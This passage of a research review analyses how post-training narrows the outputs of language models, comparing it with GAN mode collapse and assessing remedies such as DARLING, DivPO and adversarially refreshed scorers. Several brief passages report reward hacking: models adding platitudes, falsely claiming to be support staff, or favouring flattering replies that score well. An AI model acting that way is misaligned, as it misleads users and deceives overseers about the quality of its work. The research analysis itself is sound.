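Karouzos and colleagues also made the Think models answer without reasoning first, to check whether the reasoning format causes Think's narrowness. They report that diversity did not recover on any task, but in their scores the final Think model's diversity roughly doubled on the three summarisation tasks. On Reddit posts, for example, it rose from 0.161 to 0.323, where the base model has 0.353. Quality also fell. On CNN and Daily Mail articles, an AI judge preferred the model's summary to the reference summary 50% of the time, down from 98%, so some of the added variety probably consists of bad summaries. On the other tasks, diversity changed little or fell, which supports the view that the narrowing is in the model's weights.

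### Removing errors or narrowing good answers

Some loss of variety is an improvement. *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* (Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran, 2025) reports that models produce efficient code more often, but also that they write only positive reviews of books that had a mixed reception.

Karouzos and colleagues measure the diversity of correct answers separately, using prompts with at least two of them. If training reduces diversity only by removing errors, the correct answers should be as varied after training as before. The table shows the results for the final Instruct model on six tasks with checkable answers. The last column, calculated here from the published scores, is the drop in diversity among correct answers divided by the drop among all answers.

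| Task | Base, all answers | Base, correct | Instruct, all answers | Instruct, correct | Share of the drop that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (instructions with checkable constraints) | 0.349 | 0.333 | 0.154 | 0.155 | 91% |
| MATH, algebra | 0.146 | 0.119 | 0.057 | 0.057 | 70% |
| GSM8K | 0.172 | 0.135 | 0.078 | 0.074 | 65% |
| MBPP (short Python programs) | 0.291 | 0.196 | 0.069 | 0.058 | 62% |
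| MATH, geometry | 0.198 | 0.145 | 0.101 | 0.087 | 60% |
| HumanEval | 0.411 | 0.123 | 0.093 | 0.091 | 10% |

The paper gives 83% for IFEval, 57% to 64% for mathematics, 38% for MBPP and less than 10% for HumanEval. Most of these are close to the table's figures, but the one for MBPP is not. The scores for Think also give about 65% for MBPP. Since 38% is 100% minus 62%, Karouzos and colleagues may have swapped the two parts. If so, their conclusion that code loses variety mainly by losing errors holds for HumanEval but not for MBPP.

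The HumanEval figure is fragile. The base model succeeds on 1.6% of attempts, so its score for correct programs comes from the few problems it solved at least twice. A similar bias affects the other tasks to some degree, because the base model's correct answers come from easier problems on average, and easy problems may allow more or fewer solutions than hard ones. Comparing the models only on problems that both solve would be fairer.

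Still, on five of the six tasks, more than half of the loss seems to be real narrowing among correct answers. This narrowing makes it less useful to sample many answers and take the most common one. On GSM8K, such voting raises the base model's accuracy from 56% to 80% but Think's by only 0.4 points. Think has less to gain because it already scores 93%, but accuracy doesn't fully explain the difference. On algebra, an RL-Zero model and the Think model without reasoning both get about 49% of answers right, but the RL-Zero model's correct answers are twice as varied, and it gains 15 points from voting while the Think model gains 7.

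This split isn't possible for most tasks where people want variety, because those tasks have no correct answer. On creative writing, Think and Instruct lost 63% of the base model's diversity, and an AI judge preferred their stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. We don't know how much of that preference would remain if the judge were given all 16 stories together and took their similarity into account.

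### Supervised fine-tuning on its own

The Olmo results suggest that SFT narrows a model when its examples are narrow, but they can't isolate the cause. Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, using stories that begin "Once upon a time". They had an AI judge label each story's genre, location, main character's name and five other features, then measured the entropy of the labels.

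Springer and colleagues first compared released models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, with up to 72 billion parameters. Larger base models wrote more varied stories, but larger instruction-tuned models mostly wrote less varied ones. Asking a model for several stories at once helped but didn't close the gap. They also ran SFT themselves. The better a model fitted the fine-tuning data, the less varied its stories were, and adding more examples reduced variety further. This would explain why larger instruction-tuned models wrote less varied stories, since larger models fit the data more closely.

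They tested this explanation with a remedy. During pretraining, they put a short annotation before each document, listing attributes such as its topic and domain, so that the model learned a wide distribution of things to write about. During SFT, they trained the model to write a good answer for a given annotation but masked the loss on the annotation itself, so that SFT didn't directly train the model's choice of subject. On the story task, a 2.5-billion-parameter model trained this way closed about 85% of the diversity gap with the base model.

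This is better evidence than a comparison of checkpoints, because changing what SFT teaches removes most of the loss of diversity. It supports the idea that ordinary SFT makes a model copy the narrow range of subjects in its examples as well as their style. However, the method needs annotations from pretraining onwards, so developers can't simply apply it to an existing model.

None of these experiments included preference optimisation, so they don't show whether it would reduce the restored variety. If Karouzos and colleagues are right that DPO removes the most diversity where the most remains, it could undo part of the gain.

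### Default answers and the ability to give others

A model's default answers don't show whether it can still give the missing answers when asked. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, studied both the default answers and those given on request. They used multiple-choice questions about everyday decisions in which each option expresses one side of a cultural value, such as individualism or collectivism. They then trained models towards one side at a time and tested them on new questions, including some about work and family, two areas left out of the training.

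The experiments used SFT on GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4, DPO on GPT-4.1 mini, and RLHF on Llama-3.1. All three methods made the models increasingly favor the side they were trained on. With SFT, the models chose that side on nearly all new questions after a small fraction of the first pass through the data, and they also shifted toward it when answering in their own words.

As expected, models that saw only one side in training gave that side by default. More worryingly, they also became worse at taking the other side when the prompt explicitly told them to. With both RLHF and DPO, a weaker KL penalty made this loss of ability worse after the same number of training steps. Dierking and colleagues found that the models usually failed because they did not recognise which answer matched the requested view. Much less often, they recognised the answer but refused to give it. Some extra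 training on recognition alone restored much of the ability while mostly preserving the default.

The experiment shows that no training method is safe from diversity loss when the signal is one-sided. It doesn't measure how one-sided the data used to train real chatbots are, and Dierking and colleagues say their setup isn't meant to characterise deployed models, whose training mixes many objectives. It does suggest that prompting may not always recover outputs that a model no longer produces by default.

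### A million poems

Matthews and Hamilton (2026), in *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, measured finished models on a much larger scale. They combined 15 poetic forms with 248 subjects and collected about 1.13 million poems from 16 open-weight models released in 2024 and 2025, including versions of Qwen3, Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3. Every model used the word "light" in more than 40% of its poems. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B used "quiet" in 66%, and the Ministral models began almost 17% of their poems with "in twilight's hush".

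The models can use far more words than they normally do. Each model rhymed between about 3,800 and 6,900 different words, but the most common 1% of rhyming pairs made up 31% to 50% of all the pairs in its poems. In a collection of 1,442 published human poems, the top 1% made up 12%. The human collection is much smaller, though, and a larger one would contain many more rare pairs, which would probably raise the share of the top 1%. Matthews and Hamilton also point out that published poets are likely to be unusually inventive.

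Different models repeat different things. Gemma 3 models used "plea" in 26% to 53% of their poems, while no other model used it in more than 2%. Differences like this could come from each developer's fine-tuning data or from pretraining. Matthews and Hamilton tested only the final instruction-tuned versions, so their results can't show how much each stage contributed.

The two Olmo models had the least overlap in vocabulary between poems with the same form and subject. The smaller one still kept only about a third of its base model's variety in meaning, so other current models may have lost at least as much. This inference is weak because vocabulary overlap measures wording, not meaning.

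## Where the two mechanisms coincide and where they differ

Supervised fine-tuning, which uses no scorer, removed most of the diversity in the Olmo 3 Think model. A comparison with GANs can therefore explain only the loss that comes from preference optimisation and reinforcement learning. Several researchers have treated that loss as the same thing as GAN mode collapse. *Creativity Has Left the Chat* (2024) gives the most precise version in a footnote, which defines mode collapse as the result of a generator over-optimising for a specific discriminator, "which fails to adapt". The paper applies the term to RLHF to explain why the chat versions of Llama-2 kept returning to the same few outputs.

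### A frozen scorer

Write s(y) for the score that a frozen scorer gives to output y, and π(y) for the probability that the generator or policy produces y. Without a penalty, training maximises the average score:

Σ π(y) · s(y)

Moving probability from a lower-scoring output to the highest-scoring one raises the average score, so the best response is to produce the highest-scoring output every time. In a GAN, s(y) is log D(y) or −log(1 − D(y)), depending on the loss, and both are highest where D is highest. In RLHF with β close to 0, s(y) is the reward.

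The argument doesn't assume that the scorer is wrong. Korbak argues that maximising a language model's reward amounts to searching for the single text with the highest reward. He treats the resulting collapse as a separate problem from a badly specified reward or too little exploration, although both can make it worse.

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, point out that if several outputs share the top score, a policy can shift all its probability to one of them without lowering its expected score.

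*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* calls the collapse of policies "analogous" to that of GANs, but it goes too far in arguing that policies collapse even when rewards are equal. In its own formula, an outcome's logit changes at a rate equal to the outcome's probability times its advantage. If every outcome earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the logits don't change. The argument works only while some outcomes still earn less than others.

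With a KL penalty, the exact solution is the reference distribution times exp(s(y)/β), rescaled to sum to 1, whichever kind of network produced the score. For RLHF, this is the target distribution. For a GAN, suppose that the score is the discriminator's log-odds, log(D/(1 − D)), and that the reference is the current generator. The log-odds of an optimal discriminator are log(p_data/p_gen), so the solution is proportional to

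p_gen · (p_data / p_gen)^(1/β)

At β = 1 this is p_data. In the earlier example, half of the real images show cats but the generator draws cats 90% of the time. One exact step against the frozen discriminator would bring the share of cats to 75% at β = 2, 50% at β = 1, 10% at β = 0.5 and practically zero at β = 0.1. When β is below 1, the step overshoots the real share of 50%, which is the GAN version of reward sharpening.

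Ordinary GANs have no KL penalty, but the generator takes only a few small steps against each version of the discriminator, which also limits how far it can move. Language model developers sometimes set a similar limit by stopping training early. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) cites experiments by Gao and colleagues that compared early stopping with an explicit KL penalty. At the same KL distance, the penalty gave a higher score from the reward model but no gain in true reward. Hubinger and colleagues' best guess is that it doesn't matter much which limit developers use. But the experiments measured reward, and the two limits might affect diversity differently.

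### Scoring one output at a time

The frozen-scorer argument works because s(y) depends only on y. The hundredth copy of an answer gets the same score as the first.

*Improved Techniques for Training GANs* (Salimans, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2016) describes what this does to a GAN. Because the discriminator processes each image separately, its gradients may point in similar directions for many similar images, and nothing makes the generator's outputs differ. They all move towards the point that the discriminator currently rates as most realistic. The discriminator then learns to reject that point, but identical outputs get identical gradients, so they move on together. This fits the ring experiment, in which the generator's output moved from cluster to cluster.

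The usual ways of measuring language models have the same limitation. Lanchantin and colleagues note that a model can do well on accuracy or win rate while giving the same good answer every time. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) describes how the reward rises, the KL divergence stabilises and individual outputs score highly even as the model collapses. The collapse appears only in properties of the whole distribution, such as diversity and task coverage, which most RLHF training loops don't measure.

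However, a discriminator's scores depend on how often the generator produces each kind of image, because the discriminator trains on the generator's outputs. In the example above, cats score 0.36 because the generator draws too many of them. The discriminator's log-odds equal log p_data − log p_gen, and the second term penalizes whatever the generator overproduces. If the discriminator is frozen, its information about frequency goes out of date. A reward model has no such term. It learns which of two answers people prefer, and it gives an answer the same score whether the policy produces it once in a thousand attempts or every time.

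Two of the remedies for language models, inverse probability scaling and the MARA correction that GX-Chen and colleagues proposed, explicitly add a similar term.

### The reverse-KL parallel

Another argument for treating the two as one phenomenon is that both minimise a reverse KL divergence. *Toward Diverse Text Generation with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) attributes GAN collapse partly to the reverse KL term in the Jensen-Shannon divergence. Hubinger and colleagues give a similar explanation for the loss of diversity under RLHF. Pretraining minimises the forward KL, KL(human || model). If human approval measures how likely a text is under the human distribution, RLHF minimises the reverse, KL(model || human), which allows the model to leave out much of what people write. They add that this narrowing might be desirable for safety in a model meant to predict people.

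This parallel is weaker than the one about frozen scorers. GANs trained on approximations of forward KL also collapse, and Hubinger and colleagues note that the reverse KL reproduces the whole human distribution in the limit. To cure collapse, the 2018 paper proposes a text generator that minimises the reverse KL to a learned distribution that never assigns zero probability, instead of to the training data. If that helps, the choice of target matters more than the direction of the KL.

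### Different solutions, movements and starting points

The exact solution to a GAN's objective reproduces the data distribution, so a collapsed generator has not reached it. A narrow policy may have reached the optimum of its objective, because a small β makes the target distribution itself narrow. Better optimisation would therefore move the generator towards full coverage of the data, but the policy towards a narrow target.

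The two mechanisms also behave differently over time. A GAN generator hops between modes because the discriminator keeps training on the generator's latest outputs. A fixed reward doesn't change as the policy does, so the policy settles near its target or, without a KL penalty, tends to drift towards a single answer.

GAN training usually starts with a generator that has random weights and produces noise, so the generator has to learn every mode. Preference training starts from a pretrained language model that already produces a wide range of answers, and it lowers the probability of some of them.

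The updates also work differently. A GAN generator receives the slope of the discriminator's score at each image, which shifts its outputs towards nearby images that score higher. A policy usually receives only a score for each sampled answer, and the update makes that answer more or less likely. The policy can therefore shift probability between unrelated answers without going through intermediate ones, as long as it still samples both. A GAN generator that draws cats but has stopped drawing dogs needs a path of images with rising scores from cats to dogs to start drawing them again.

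### Predictions that tell the mechanisms apart

If diversity loss worked like GAN mode collapse in every respect, the same changes to training should have the same effects on both. The frozen-scorer argument and the differences above lead to different predictions for four changes:

| Change | GAN generator | Policy under a fixed reward | Tested? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer training | Keeps moving between modes | Settles near its target, or on one answer if there is no penalty | GAN: on toy data. Policy: partly |
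| Larger β (stronger pull to the starting model) | Stays close to noise and gains no modes | Keeps more variety and earns less reward | GAN: no. Policy: yes, in small models |
| Frozen scorer | Stops hopping and collapses onto the highest-scoring output | No change, since this is the normal set-up | GAN: only indirectly |
| Better-balanced scorer (accurate and in step with the generator) | Covers more modes | Stays narrow if β is small | GAN: yes, with mixed results. Policy: by calculation only |

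**Longer training.** *Detecting Mode Collapse in Language Models via Narration* conflicts with the first row. It describes GAN collapse as a kind of overfitting that makes the generator more repetitive the longer it trains, and suggests that "overalignment" may have done the same to OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo. But on the ring, the generator produced about one cluster at a time throughout training, and only the choice of cluster changed. By contrast, the planning policy that Wang and colleagues trained without a penalty kept losing paths until it had one for each pair of points. A diversity score alone can't show whether a policy has settled on one answer or keeps switching between answers, because variety is low at any moment in both cases. A good test would record which answers dominate at each checkpoint.

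The toy policies of GX-Chen and colleagues and the planning model both kept more variety when β, the weight on the KL penalty, was larger. *SuperHF* (2023) reports the same for a supervised alternative to RLHF. Strong optimisation led models to append platitudes to their answers or claim to work in a big technology company's support team. With a KL coefficient of 0.35, the reward levelled off slightly lower, but the answers were barely more alike than the base LLaMA model's. *SuperHF* doesn't use policy gradient, so its coefficient may not be comparable with the β of ordinary RLHF.

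Classic RLHF trains a language model against a frozen scorer. In the closest GAN experiment, Metz and colleagues used scores from past discriminators, which made training less stable, but they didn't freeze the discriminators completely.

**Better-balanced scorer.** In the experiments with stacked digits and celebrity faces, larger discriminators gave the generator more variety. *PacGAN* (Lin, Khetan and colleagues, 2017) found no clear effect from varying the number of discriminator parameters by a factor of ten on a grid of 25 clusters, so the benefit depends on the task. For policies, the target formula implies that a more accurate reward model would not prevent the loss of variety when β is small, because a small β sharpens even a perfectly accurate reward. An experiment could test this by training the same policy at the same β with reward models of different accuracy. MARA hints at the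 result, since it aims for variety by making the reward reflect people's preferences less faithfully.

### Scoring outputs as a group: GANs

If scoring outputs one at a time contributes to both kinds of narrowing, scoring several together should help with both. Suppose two answers, A and B, are equally good, and a pair of answers scores 1 if they differ and 0 if they are the same. A policy that gives A with probability p scores 2p(1 − p) on average, which is highest at p = 1/2. This average is not a weighted average of fixed scores for single outputs, so the best policy can give varied outputs even if the scorer stays frozen.

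Salimans and colleagues tried this early on in GANs, with *minibatch discrimination*. An extra layer in the discriminator compares each image's features with those of every other image in the batch, turns each distance d into a closeness, exp(−d), and adds these up. The discriminator still judges each image separately, but it can use the total as side information, and near-copies produce unusually high totals. On CIFAR-10, they measured the Inception score, which is high when a classifier recognises each image confidently and the images belong to many classes. Removing the minibatch features lowered the score a great deal, and by more than removing the class labels did. Progressive GAN later used a simpler statistic. According to *How Generative Adversarial Networks and Their Variants Work* (2017), it averages the standard deviation of each feature across the batch.

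Lin and colleagues simplified the idea further. Their *packed* discriminator takes m images joined into one input, either all real or all generated, and classifies the whole pack as real or generated. Only the input layer has to be larger.

A small calculation shows why packing penalises missing modes in particular. Suppose the ten digits are equally common in the data, and compare two generators. One never draws two of the digits and draws the other eight equally often. The other draws all ten, but five of them 14% of the time each and the other five 6% of the time each. When it judges single images, the best possible discriminator is right 60% of the time against either generator. When it judges pairs, it is right 68% of the time against the generator with missing digits and 62% of the time against the uneven one. Lin and colleagues prove a general version of this result.

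PacGAN tests packing on the stacked-digits data set, which has 1,000 modes. The first column of the table shows results for networks of ordinary size, and the others are for the small networks from the unrolling experiment, whose discriminator is a quarter or half the size of the generator.

| Modes covered, out of 1,000 | Ordinary networks | Small, quarter-size discriminator | Small, half-size discriminator |
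|---|---|---|---|
| Standard DCGAN | 79 | 79 | 488 |
| Unrolled GAN (10 steps for the small networks) | 49 | 327 | 817 |
| Minibatch discrimination | 25 | 264 | 837 |
| Packs of 2 | 1,000 | 485 | 841 |
| Packs of 4 | 1,000 | 667 | 820 |

With ordinary networks, packs of two covered every mode in all ten runs. Lin and colleagues took the unrolling results from earlier papers and trained their own small networks for five times as long as Metz and colleagues had, so the comparison with unrolling is not entirely fair. The comparison with the standard DCGAN is fairer, because Lin and colleagues ran both versions themselves and changed only the discriminator's input.

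Minibatch discrimination did worse than no remedy on the ordinary networks, where training was very unstable. Lin and colleagues suggest this may be because its discriminator had 48 million parameters, compared with 4.3 million in the standard one. *ComGAN* (2023), a later design that also uses several images at once, repeats the theoretical result that larger packs penalise collapse more. But packs of four did no better than packs of two in the half-size column.

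Packing also helped a Wasserstein GAN, whose critic can be trained to its optimum without its gradients vanishing. On small networks, the unpacked version covered 314 of the 1,000 modes, while packs of two, in which the critic judges images in pairs, covered 928. A well-trained critic therefore didn't prevent the loss of modes here.

### Scoring outputs as a group: language models

The closest equivalent for language models is a reward that depends on the other answers to the same prompt. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces one called DARLING. The model writes eight answers to a prompt, and a classifier determines whether each pair has the same meaning. Each answer's reward is its quality score multiplied by its diversity, which is the share of the other seven answers that differ from it in meaning.

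To see how this changes the frozen-scorer argument, suppose that there are two kinds of answer, with quality scores of 1 and 0.5. A policy that maximises quality alone ends up giving only the better kind. Under DARLING's update rule with groups of eight and no KL penalty, the two kinds balance at about 72% and 28%, because the rarer kind earns a higher diversity score whenever it appears. (This is a calculation from the rule, not a measurement.)

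Li, Zhang and colleagues trained two instruction-tuned Llama models on 10,000 prompts from WildChat. They counted the different answers each model gave on NoveltyBench, a test of variety, and measured quality by win rate on AlpacaEval, with GPT-4o as the judge.

| | 8B model, different answers | 8B model, win rate | 70B model, different answers | 70B model, win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 5.28 | 31.9% | 2.95 | 44.6% |
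| GRPO, quality only | 2.08 | 48.7% | 2.31 | 73.3% |
| GRPO, higher reward for unlikely answers | 3.53 | 45.6% | 3.15 | 69.5% |
| DivPO | 4.34 | 43.5% | not run | not run |
| DARLING | 5.49 | 55.2% | 4.26 | 80.4% |

Training on quality alone removed about 60% of the smaller model's distinct answers, although the model had already been through post-training. DARLING kept all of them and had the best win rate. When asked where to shop for a leather wallet, the larger model originally answered "Amazon" all four times. After DARLING training, it suggested Fossil, Bellroy, Coach and Bellroy again, each with a long justification, even though the user had asked for a single suggestion without reasoning.

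The count of different answers probably overstates DARLING's diversity, because its classifier learned from the same human annotations as the one in NoveltyBench. The policy was in effect trained on something close to the test. The win rates don't have this problem. A reward for diversity can raise diversity whatever caused the loss. The larger model ended up more varied than it was before RL, so DARLING must have made up for some narrowing from earlier stages. Its success is therefore only weak evidence that scoring answers one at a time caused the original loss.

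DivPO, the method of Lanchantin and colleagues, chooses training examples by comparing answers within a group. For each prompt, the policy writes a group of answers and a reward model scores them. DPO normally trains the model to prefer the best answer to the worst. DivPO instead trains it to prefer the most unusual of the high-scoring answers to the most typical of the low-scoring ones.

Lanchantin and colleagues tested DivPO on a task that asks for a random person's first name, birthplace and occupation, with a reward of 1 for any answer in the right format. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct called the person Astrid more than 10% of the time. Ordinary DPO narrowed the answers, more severely when the model trained on its own fresh answers (*online*) than on a fixed set (*offline*). They explain that online training is prone to collapse because the training data narrow along with the model. Online DivPO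 produced up to 30% more unique attributes than the starting model and up to 46% more than online DPO. They also report a 75% increase in the diversity of stories.

Two measures of how unusual a persona is worked about equally well. One counted how often a word occurred in the pool, and the other used the answer's probability under the model, which needs no pool. This suggests that information about how often the policy gives an answer is what matters, and that comparing the answers in a group is only one way to get it.

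*Forty Shades of Blue* (September 2026) introduced MoDA, which gives the policy six copies of the same prompt, each with a different instruction such as "You are role 3". Each answer earns a quality reward plus a bonus for its distance from the most similar of the other five. Using the nearest answer is stricter than using the average, as DARLING does. If eight answers form two groups of four near-copies, DARLING gives each answer an average diversity of 4/7, while a nearest-answer bonus would be close to zero.

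MoDA raised the average embedding distance between answers to 0.482, compared with 0.274 for the best DivPO baseline, and the Vendi score from 2.86 to 4.4. The trained Qwen3-8B model also did better on seven general tests than before training. When asked 100 times to name a shade of blue, it gave 40 different shades, while the original model gave about 18. Without the role instructions, the model goes back to its standard behaviour, which the paper presents as an advantage for factual questions. MoDA therefore teaches a model to give varied answers across six slightly different prompts rather than to broaden its answers to any single prompt.

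The language model methods also lack packing's comparison with real data. A packed discriminator compares groups of generated images with groups of real ones, so it can detect a group that is too varied as well as one that is too uniform. DARLING, DivPO and MoDA reward difference for its own sake. To keep the policy from earning the reward with useless variety, DARLING multiplies diversity by quality and DivPO sets a quality threshold. MoDA gives the diversity bonus only to answers that score above a threshold based on the original model's answers, and it also penalises excess length and switching languages. None of these safeguards measures how much variety is appropriate for a prompt, which would require a set of human answers for comparison.

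## What updating the scorer should do to diversity in theory

*Refreshing the scorer* means retraining the reward model or discriminator on the policy's recent outputs while the policy is still training. A GAN does this throughout, but classic RLHF freezes its reward model. The effect of a refresh on diversity depends on what the new scorer learns to compare, and there are three main options:

- **New preference labels.** Raters compare pairs of the policy's recent answers, and the reward model trains on their choices.
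- **Exposed mistakes.** The reward model trains on bad outputs that it had wrongly scored high.
- **A discriminator.** The scorer learns to tell the policy's outputs from a *reference corpus*, a set of human-written texts.

Only the discriminator's scores depend on how often the policy gives an answer.

### New preference labels

In the Saturday question, 60% of raters prefer a hike to a film. At β = 0.1, with a reference model that gives both equal probability, the target probability of the hike is 98%. If the policy reaches this target and the developer collects new comparisons of its answers, only about 4% of the pairs contain one hike and one film, but raters still choose the hike in 60% of those. The refitted reward model therefore has the same reward gap of 0.405 as before, and the target stays at 98%, because the film's reward does not rise when the film becomes rare.

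New labels remove false peaks, but this restores variety only if the remaining answers are about equally good. Suppose the policy could also give a long, flattering reply that names no activity. The original reward model was trained on few replies like this and scores them 1, compared with 0.405 for the hike and 0 for the film. With equal reference probabilities and β = 0.1, the flattering reply gets 99.7% of the target distribution. If new labels lower its score to −1, its share falls almost to zero, but the hike then gets 98%. Raters like the new target better, but it is still narrow. If raters were evenly split between hikes and films, the same correction would leave a 50/50 target.

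The correction also depends on which pairs the raters see. The Bradley-Terry model learns only differences between scores, so comparing two flattering replies can't show that both are worse than a hike. A policy that gives the flattering reply 99.7% of the time produces a pair with only one flattering reply about once in 190 comparisons. Developers would probably have to add answers from the reference model or from earlier versions of the policy to the comparisons.

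Raters usually compare two answers to one prompt, so they can't see from the comparison how often the policy repeats itself. Rarity might still affect the scores if raters mark down phrases they have already read many times that day.

### Exposed mistakes

Developers can also deliberately search for a reward model's errors. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* does this for models that score each step of a mathematical solution. A second network, the generator, rewrites a correct step. It earns +1 if the new step is wrong and the reward model accepts it, 0 if the new step is wrong and the reward model rejects it, and −1 if the new step is still correct. The reward model earns +1 for each correct judgement and −1 for each mistake.

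The errors become subtler as training goes on. On a problem about a die, the generator at first miscounted the odd numbers. Later it got all the arithmetic right but weighted two cases equally, although one was twice as likely as the other.

In theory, training the reward model on whether each step is correct helps diversity more than training it on new preference labels, which record which of two steps people like better. Suppose A and B are both correct, but the reward model scores them 0.9 and 0.8 because B is unusual. If β = 0.1 and the reference model gives A and B equal probability, the target distribution gives A 73%. If training brings both scores to 1, the target becomes 50/50. If the reference model favored one of them, equal rewards would leave that imbalance in the target.

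This relies on accurate labels. In the paper, a program labels each step by comparing it with a reference solution, using measures such as text similarity and the order of operations. The program could label a valid step as an error because it takes a different route. If the reward model learned to give B a score of 0, B's share of the target would fall to about 0.005%.

ARM, a related method that the paper uses as a baseline, carries a similar risk. It looks for samples that score above average but whose scores vary unusually widely between two reward models trained from different random seeds. Good but unusual answers are probably among those on which the two models disagree, so training against such samples could make unusual answers even less common.

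### Comparing the policy with a corpus

Write ρ(y) for the share of answer y in the corpus and π(y) for its share of the policy's answers. The best possible discriminator has the same form as in a GAN:

D(y) = ρ(y) / (ρ(y) + π(y))

Suppose the corpus contains answers A and B equally often, but the policy gives A 90% of the time. As in the cat and dog example, A then scores 0.36 and B scores 0.83.

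To see where this leads, let the reward be some function of D. Since D depends only on the ratio w = ρ/π, we can write the reward as h(w). The policy's average reward is

Σ π(y) · h(ρ(y) / π(y))

The average of w over the policy's answers is Σ ρ(y), which is 1. If h is strictly concave, meaning that its graph bends downwards, the average of h(w) can't exceed h(1), and it equals h(1) only if w is the same for every answer, which happens only when the policy matches the corpus. In the example with D as the reward, the average reward is 0.40 for the 90/10 policy and 0.50 for an even one.

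The shortfall from h(1) is an *f-divergence*, one of a family of distances between distributions that includes both directions of KL and the Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence. The reward function determines which f-divergence the policy minimises.

This idea comes from imitation learning, where an agent such as a simulated robot learns from recordings of an expert. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, trained a discriminator to tell the agent's actions from the expert's and used its output as the agent's reward. They showed that this method, GAIL, minimises the JS divergence between the agent's behaviour and the expert's, minus an optional entropy bonus, and that the same construction works for a range of other f-divergences. Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu (2019), in *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods*, put several of these methods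 into a common form.

*Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) brought the approach to language models with a method called VARL, which multiplies the discriminator's score by 1 if a verifier marks the answer correct and by 0 if it marks it wrong. The table shows scores for the 90/10 policy under four reward functions, calculated from their formulas.

| Reward | Method | Divergence | A (90% of answers) | B (10% of answers) |
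|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | VARL | Vincze–Le Cam | 0.36 | 0.83 |
| −log(1 − D) | GAIL | Jensen-Shannon | 0.44 | 1.79 |
| log(D / (1 − D)) | AIRL | Reverse KL | −0.59 | 1.61 |
| −w · log w | FAIRL | Forward KL | 0.33 | −8.05 |

The first three rewards favour the rare answer B. The fourth favours A, so it would make the policy narrower, although its average is exactly −KL(ρ || π). This happens because the f-divergence describes the average reward after the discriminator has adapted to the policy, while each policy update treats the discriminator as fixed. The two calculations agree for AIRL and differ harmlessly for VARL. With the discriminator held fixed, the VARL update follows the gradient of −KL(ρ || m), where m is the equal mixture of corpus and policy. This KL averages over the corpus, so it penalises missing answers, and it is zero only when the policy matches the corpus.

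Ghasemipour and colleagues themselves note that the forward-KL reward severely punishes behaviour that the expert shows more often than the agent. In their experiments on simulated robots, this reward still did about as well as AIRL. They add that testing the two directions of KL properly would require experts whose behaviour has several modes.

Damani and colleagues chose D as the reward because it is always positive and never exceeds 1. With the AIRL reward, a correct answer of type A would score −0.59 and a wrong answer 0, so the policy could gain by answering incorrectly.

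The verifier also shifts the end point away from the corpus. Suppose the policy's attempts at A always pass the verifier, but its attempts at B pass only half the time. Without a KL penalty, the policy settles where attempting either answer earns the same average reward. B then makes up 17% of the correct answers, compared with 50% in the corpus. A policy trained on a discriminator's score multiplied by a verifier's should therefore still underproduce the kinds of answer it finds hard.

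### Overshooting the corpus

The proof shows that the policy does best by matching the corpus, but not that training will lead it to do so. Ghasemipour and colleagues state that the procedure converges if the discriminator is optimal in every round, citing the proof from the original GAN paper. This claim can be true only if the policy changes a little at a time. Otherwise the policy would alternate between producing only A and only B, like the generator of cats and dogs.

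A KL penalty softens these jumps. Suppose the reference model gives A and B equal probability and the reward is D. In each round, the discriminator becomes optimal for the current policy, and the policy then moves all the way to its new target, where

odds of A = exp((D(A) − D(B)) / β)

The table shows the percentage of A after each round. These figures are calculated from the formula and don't come from a paper or a trained model.

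| Round | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.2 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| 1 | 38 | 28 | 8 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 53 | 61 | 92 | 99.8 |
| 3 | 49 | 44 | 7 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 50 | 53 | 93 | 99.9 |

At β = 1 the policy settles at 50% A, the same share as in the corpus. At β = 0.1 it keeps swinging between almost no A and almost only A. In any one round it has collapsed as badly as a policy under a frozen reward, and its movement across rounds resembles that of the GAN generator moving around the ring.

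The switch between the two patterns comes at β = 0.25. To see this, suppose A's share is slightly above one half, at 0.5 + ε. Then D(A) is about 0.5 − ε/2 and D(B) about 0.5 + ε/2, so the reward gap is −ε. Dividing by β gives the new log-odds of A, −ε/β. Near 50%, a small change in log-odds changes the probability by a quarter as much, so the next share is

0.5 − ε / (4β)

Each round reverses the sign of the deviation and multiplies its size by 1/(4β), so the deviation shrinks if β is above 0.25 and grows if β is below 0.25. The threshold is the same for any number of answers, as long as the reference model matches the corpus.

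The threshold differs between rewards because some change more than others in response to a small imbalance. The same calculation gives 0.5 for GAIL's reward and 1 for AIRL's. With AIRL's reward at β = 1, the policy would alternate between 90% A and 10% A indefinitely. VARL's bounded reward is the most stable of the three, but if the discriminator can easily recognise everything the policy writes, D is close to 0 for every answer and the policy learns little from the differences.

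With a refreshed discriminator, lowering β therefore moves the balance point closer to the corpus but makes it harder to reach. Under a frozen reward model, lowering β narrows the target instead.

### What damps the swings

Raising β above the threshold stops the swings, but it also anchors the policy more strongly to the reference model. This does no harm in the example because the reference is already even. If the reference instead gives A 80% and the corpus gives it 50%, the policy settles at about 75% A when β = 1. At β = 0.1 the balance point is about 60%, but a policy that moves all the way to its target each round won't settle there.

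*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* also uses a penalty to stop its two networks from cycling. It argues that KL and entropy terms guarantee convergence because they make each network's objective strongly concave in its own policy. Strong concavity is enough in a zero-sum game, but the paper's game isn't zero-sum. The penalties would also have to outweigh the interaction between the two networks, which seems doubtful at the paper's weights of 0.01.

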